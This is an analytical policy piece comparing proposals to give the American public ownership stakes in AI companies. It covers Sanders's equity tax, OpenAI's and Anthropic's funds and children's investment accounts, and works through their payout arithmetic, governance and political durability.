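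A company would pay Sanders's tax by giving the Treasury enough new shares to own 50% of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so its existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. Rudolf Meidner's plan for Sweden, which also relied on new shares, would have needed decades to reach 50%.

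Whenever the company later issued shares to employees or investors, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. This would protect the public from the dilution that small shareholders suffered in Russia, but it would make raising money expensive. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which implies that the company was worth $900 billion beforehand. If the fund had already owned half, its stake would have grown from $450 billion to $482.5 billion without the fund investing anything. The existing private owners would have borne this $32.5 billion cost, half of the money raised.

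The new shares would have to match the company's existing classes of stock, which matters at companies whose founders hold special voting shares. According to Anthropic's filing to go public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by its founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust's special shares will elect most of the board. With only ordinary shares, the government would own half of Anthropic but have at most about a quarter of the votes on most matters.

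Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations. The separated company could not share directors with a company outside AI or take part in a joint venture with one. A company that underpaid the tax could end up owing the government a 60% stake.

Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders or another member would have to reintroduce this one. If it passed, President Trump could veto it.

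### Where the yearly payment would come from

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders suggests that 5% of the fund could provide more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. Five percent of the $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. If AI share prices halved, the payment would fall to about $515. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives a figure twelve times too high in its headline. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of the fund.

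The summary of the U.S. Senate bill describes the 5% as a yearly dividend that the fund will pay. The bill itself only authorizes Congress to appropriate that amount, so Congress would still have to vote for the money. Congress could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. Americans would have no more right to a check than Alaskans had after the *Wielechowski* ruling, and they would lack the three decades of full payments that made Alaska's politicians afraid to touch the dividend.

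The source of the cash is even less certain. The U.S. Senate text bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, which leaves company dividends as its main source of income, but the bill does not require companies to pay dividends. Fortune (2026) described the $1,000 checks as coming from an expected 5% dividend from the AI companies, but the 5% in the bill is a share of the fund's value.

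The companies would have to pay out twice what the fund needed, because the other shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half. A $350 billion draw would require $700 billion in dividends every year. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, would have to pay about $48 billion of that. Mowshowitz (2026) says in a section heading of *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the filing, that there will be no dividends. He puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion, which would cover less than three years of such payments. The company has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

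Bolivia's fund had the same problem in 1997, although its companies paid some dividends. An AI fund that promised 5% and received almost nothing would face a larger gap.

The commission running the fund might choose to sell shares, since the bill does not expressly forbid it. The table assumes the commission sold 5% of the fund's remaining shares each year to make the payment. The table leaves out population growth and any shares the fund received from new issues.

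| Years of sales | Stake left | Yearly payment per person if share prices stay flat | Yearly payment per person if share prices rise 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $1,030 | $1,030 |
| 5 | 39% | $800 | $1,020 |
| 10 | 30% | $620 | $1,000 |
| 25 | 14% | $290 | $970 |

If AI companies grew quickly, the public could receive a steady income from a shrinking stake. But it would lose influence much sooner than income, because one year of sales would reduce the fund's stake to 47.5%, too little to guarantee that it could block a vote. Congress could avoid sales by paying for the checks with taxes or borrowing, but then the checks would no longer come from the fund's returns.

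The limit on the draw would also follow the stock market closely. The bill applies the 5% to the average of the fund's month-end values during the same fiscal year. If prices halved at the start of a year and stayed there, the limit would halve at once. Alaska's older five-year average would take six years to adjust fully. The bill's method protects the capital better after a crash, but the exact limit would be unknown until the year ended. For companies without a market price, the Treasury secretary would choose a reasonable valuation method, and one that produced higher values would allow a larger draw.

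The public would own half of the companies, so it would bear half of any fall in their value. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear any losses and the federal government would not. The office is right that the government would owe nothing, since it would not have paid for the shares.

### What the commission could do with its votes

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose four members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Because the bill does not stagger their terms, one president could appoint the whole commission within a short period.

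Only one seat on the commission is reserved for someone with experience managing a large fund. The other members would include representatives of labor and public safety, and experts in AI and privacy. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it would not be required to seek high returns.

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. It would place as many representatives as possible on each company's board. These representatives could pursue the commission's goals even if that reduced the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

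These powers serve Sanders's other aim of letting the public slow AI development, but they conflict with the payment. A director who delayed a profitable model because it was unsafe might be doing what the bill intended, but the delay could reduce the fund's value and the checks. Norway mostly avoids this conflict by holding small stakes in thousands of companies.

American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that rival companies could end up acting together if government representatives pursue the same agenda on every board. American antitrust law restricts people from serving on the boards of competing companies for this reason. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when every representative has the same mandated goals. The commission would have to publish a record of each vote at least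 quarterly, which would help, but the record would not show what directors discussed in private.

Sanders's commission would have far more power over companies than the boards of Sweden's union-run funds did, so an opposition party would have a stronger reason to abolish it.

### Five percent for a government fund

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents this and other ideas as a way to start a conversation, not as draft legislation. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the company's wish to include "every citizen—including those not invested in financial markets". AI companies would supply some of the starting money, and the fund would invest in a range of long-term assets, including businesses outside AI. That would make it more like Norway's fund than Sanders's, because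 a slump in AI shares would affect only part of the portfolio.

A more specific idea emerged in July. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund. Not every company had joined the talks. A few days later, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

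In early June, President Trump was already planning to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. His administration had taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan found no legal mechanism for giving AI shares to the public. Later that month, Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still exploring the idea.

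Trump had also called for a national wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order, which did not mention AI as a reason. *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* (Leddy) quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who pointed out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

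A 5% stake would be worth little to each person at current valuations. The table uses the $850 billion that Stan gives for OpenAI and Anthropic's valuation from May. It assumes the fund would pay out 5% of the stake's value each year, shared among 340 million people.

| Stake | Value of the stake | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $125 | $6 |
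| 5% of Anthropic | $48 billion | $142 | $7 |
| 5% of both | $91 billion | $267 | $13 |
| 50% of the companies covered by the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

Alaska's fund holds about $120,000 per resident. For a 5% stake to pay every American $1,000 a year, the companies that contributed would have to be worth about $136 trillion.

Companies might agree to the smaller stake. It would leave their managers in control, and investors could still expect to keep most of the gains. If AI made the companies many times more valuable, the public would share in that growth without risking tax money. But a company that volunteers a stake may expect something from the government in return, such as lighter regulation.

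### Anthropic's own fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on October 18, 2026. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. It suggested the fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, and named workers affected by AI as one group it could help. None of the shares may be used for lobbying or political donations.

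Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that it had contributed about 847 million shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the relevant passages, found no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing. The shares were worth about $48 billion at May's valuation, though the company had not yet set a price for its public offering.

The board may add up to another 2% of the company, or nothing, each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the offering price. Three steps would take the price to 3.375 times its starting level and the fund to as much as 11% of the company. If Anthropic listed at $965 billion, that stake would then be worth roughly $360 billion. The price must be above a milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days, so a brief jump would not count.

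The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Until the board approves a governance structure, the fund decides who receives money, and it may sell the shares or give them away. The shares carry no votes, but would generally convert to voting shares if the fund sold them to an outside buyer. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between ways of giving.

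No member of the public has a claim on the shares, so the fund is not yet a form of broad public ownership. A 5% draw would come to about $2.4 billion a year, or $7 per American. The same money would give $2,400 each to a million workers who had lost their jobs. Targeting it would do more good than a tiny universal payment, but would leave most people with no reason to defend the fund.

The public would be better protected if the board moved the shares to an independent trust with fixed beneficiaries, because a later board could not easily take them back. In Sweden, giving the union funds' money to research foundations made it similarly hard to take back. If Anthropic keeps the shares in its subsidiary, its commitment will last only as long as its directors support it.

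### AI shares in personal accounts

Congress could instead give people AI shares in their own names. A 2025 tax law already created investment accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money stays locked until the year the child turns 18. The accounts must hold broad, low-cost funds of mainly American shares. Through these funds, they will hold shares in some AI companies as those companies join the major stock indexes, but Congress would have to change the law to add a separate block of AI shares.

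If Congress divided a 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic among the roughly 73 million children in the US, each would get about $1,240. Children would have time to benefit from long-term growth, and the government could not vote the shares or redirect a yearly payment. But adults would get nothing, including those most likely to lose work to AI in the next few years.

Families short of money could press legislators to open the accounts early, as they did in Chile and Peru. This is a reason to set a minimum balance in advance. Many owners would probably also sell once they could, as many holders of Singapore Telecom shares did.

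### The terms side by side

The table leaves out President Trump's idea, which had no detailed terms to compare.

| Proposal | Who would hold title | Who could sell | Limit on the draw | Who could change the terms | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | A fund in the US Treasury | The commission, though no payment may require it | 5% of the year's average value, if Congress appropriates it | Congress | Meidner's plan for the shares, Bolivia for the payment |
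| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A national fund | Probably its managers | Not set | Congress | Norway |
| 5% from each leading AI company | A government fund | Not set | Not set | Congress | Alaska, with far less money per person |
| Anthropic's fund | A subsidiary of Anthropic | Anthropic's board | None yet | Anthropic's board | No close match |
| AI shares in children's accounts | Each child | The owner, from about 18 | Locked until then | Congress | Chile and Peru |

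None of the government proposals would have the constitutional protection that the principal of Alaska's fund has. Supporters are unlikely to obtain it, because amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

### How AI shares differ from oil revenue

The comparison with Alaska and Norway is weakest on the source of the wealth. DeHaven points out that those governments built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders's bill describes AI as "a public resource" too, because companies trained it on humanity's books, art, computer code and conversations. This is a serious argument for sharing the gains, but it does not give the government legal title to the companies. Oil producers accepted Alaska's royalties when they signed their leases, whereas AI investors would lose half their ownership under a law passed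 after they invested. They would probably argue in court that the government had taken their property without compensation.

Oil revenue also arrives as cash, which a government can spread across thousands of investments, as Norway does. The Sanders fund would hold shares in a single industry, and its payments would shrink in a slump that might also put AI workers out of work. Its managers could reduce this risk by selling AI shares and buying others, but they would give up the votes that Sanders wants them to use. The diversified fund that OpenAI proposes would be less exposed to this risk.

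Unlike an oil field, a company can move its legal home abroad, and its researchers can leave. Under the Sanders bill, a company that reincorporated abroad would usually still count as American if its former shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a large part of its business stayed in the United States. The rule makes an exception for companies with substantial operations in their new country. It would be better at stopping companies from moving only on paper than at preventing new rivals from gradually growing elsewhere.

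Staff account for more of an AI company's value than of an oil field's, and companies often pay them in shares. Suppose the fund and private owners each held 100 shares of a company, and the company granted 10 new shares to employees. It would have to give the fund another 10 to keep the fund's stake at 50%. The private owners' stake would then fall from 50% to 45.5%, rather than to 47.6%. Companies might respond by offering employees less stock, which would make it easier for foreign rivals to hire them.

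Unlike a single donation of shares, the Sanders bill would also cover any new American company whose AI business passed the $200 million threshold. If a start-up overtook OpenAI, the public would own half of the start-up. A fund given 5% of today's leading AI companies would not have this protection. Neither plan would help if foreign companies won the market, or if competition pushed prices so low that customers received most of the benefit.

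### A regulator with a stake in the companies

Every government proposal that involves shares in American AI companies would create a conflict of interest. DeHaven, quoted by Leddy, says the federal government already "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," and concludes that it could not stay neutral if it also owned them. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the same concern about the smaller 5% stake.

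The conflict grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a new safety rule reduced the companies' value by 10%. The Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $103 per person. A fund with 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic would lose about $9 billion, and the payment would fall by just over a dollar. A government that owned half the industry would have a strong financial reason to reject the rule, and voters who relied on the payment might also want it rejected.

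Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, makes a related argument that the government would have major control over the companies and an incentive never to let them fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company, but it does not stop Congress from using other money. Congress might be more willing to fund a rescue if a bankruptcy would end the checks.

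Supporters can reasonably reply that the government already has a stake in these companies' success. It collects 21% of their taxable profits through the corporate income tax, and it wants them to compete with Chinese companies. Ownership would increase an existing conflict of interest and make it more visible. It might also let the public stop dangerous work more quickly than by passing a new regulation, since board members can see a company's plans before it acts.

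Under the bill, commissioners could not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. These rules address commissioners' private interests but not the government's own interest in a rising share price.

A higher tax on AI profits would give the public a share of the returns without giving the government votes or board seats. But it would raise little while the companies reinvested their earnings, and Congress could spend the revenue as it arrived. Taking shares would capture value before profits appear. Taking nonvoting shares would be a compromise, giving the government the same financial interest in the companies but no direct control.

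### How a later Congress could end the payments

If the Sanders bill became law, a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law. That would usually require the support of both houses and the president, which is more than Sweden's government needed in 1991. The shares would therefore be fairly hard to remove once the Treasury held them.

The yearly payment would be much easier to end, because Congress would only have to leave it out of the budget. A divided Congress that could not agree to repeal the fund might also fail to agree on the payment. The government would then keep half of the companies and their votes while residents received nothing.

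The timing of the payments could matter a great deal. If Congress paid everyone $1,000 for several years before the fund's opponents took power, those opponents would have to explain to 340 million people why the checks were stopping. If the companies paid no dividends at first, the fund would start with its most controversial feature, government votes in private companies, but without the checks, its most popular one. A fund with 5% stakes would provoke much less opposition, but few people would protest losing $13 a year.
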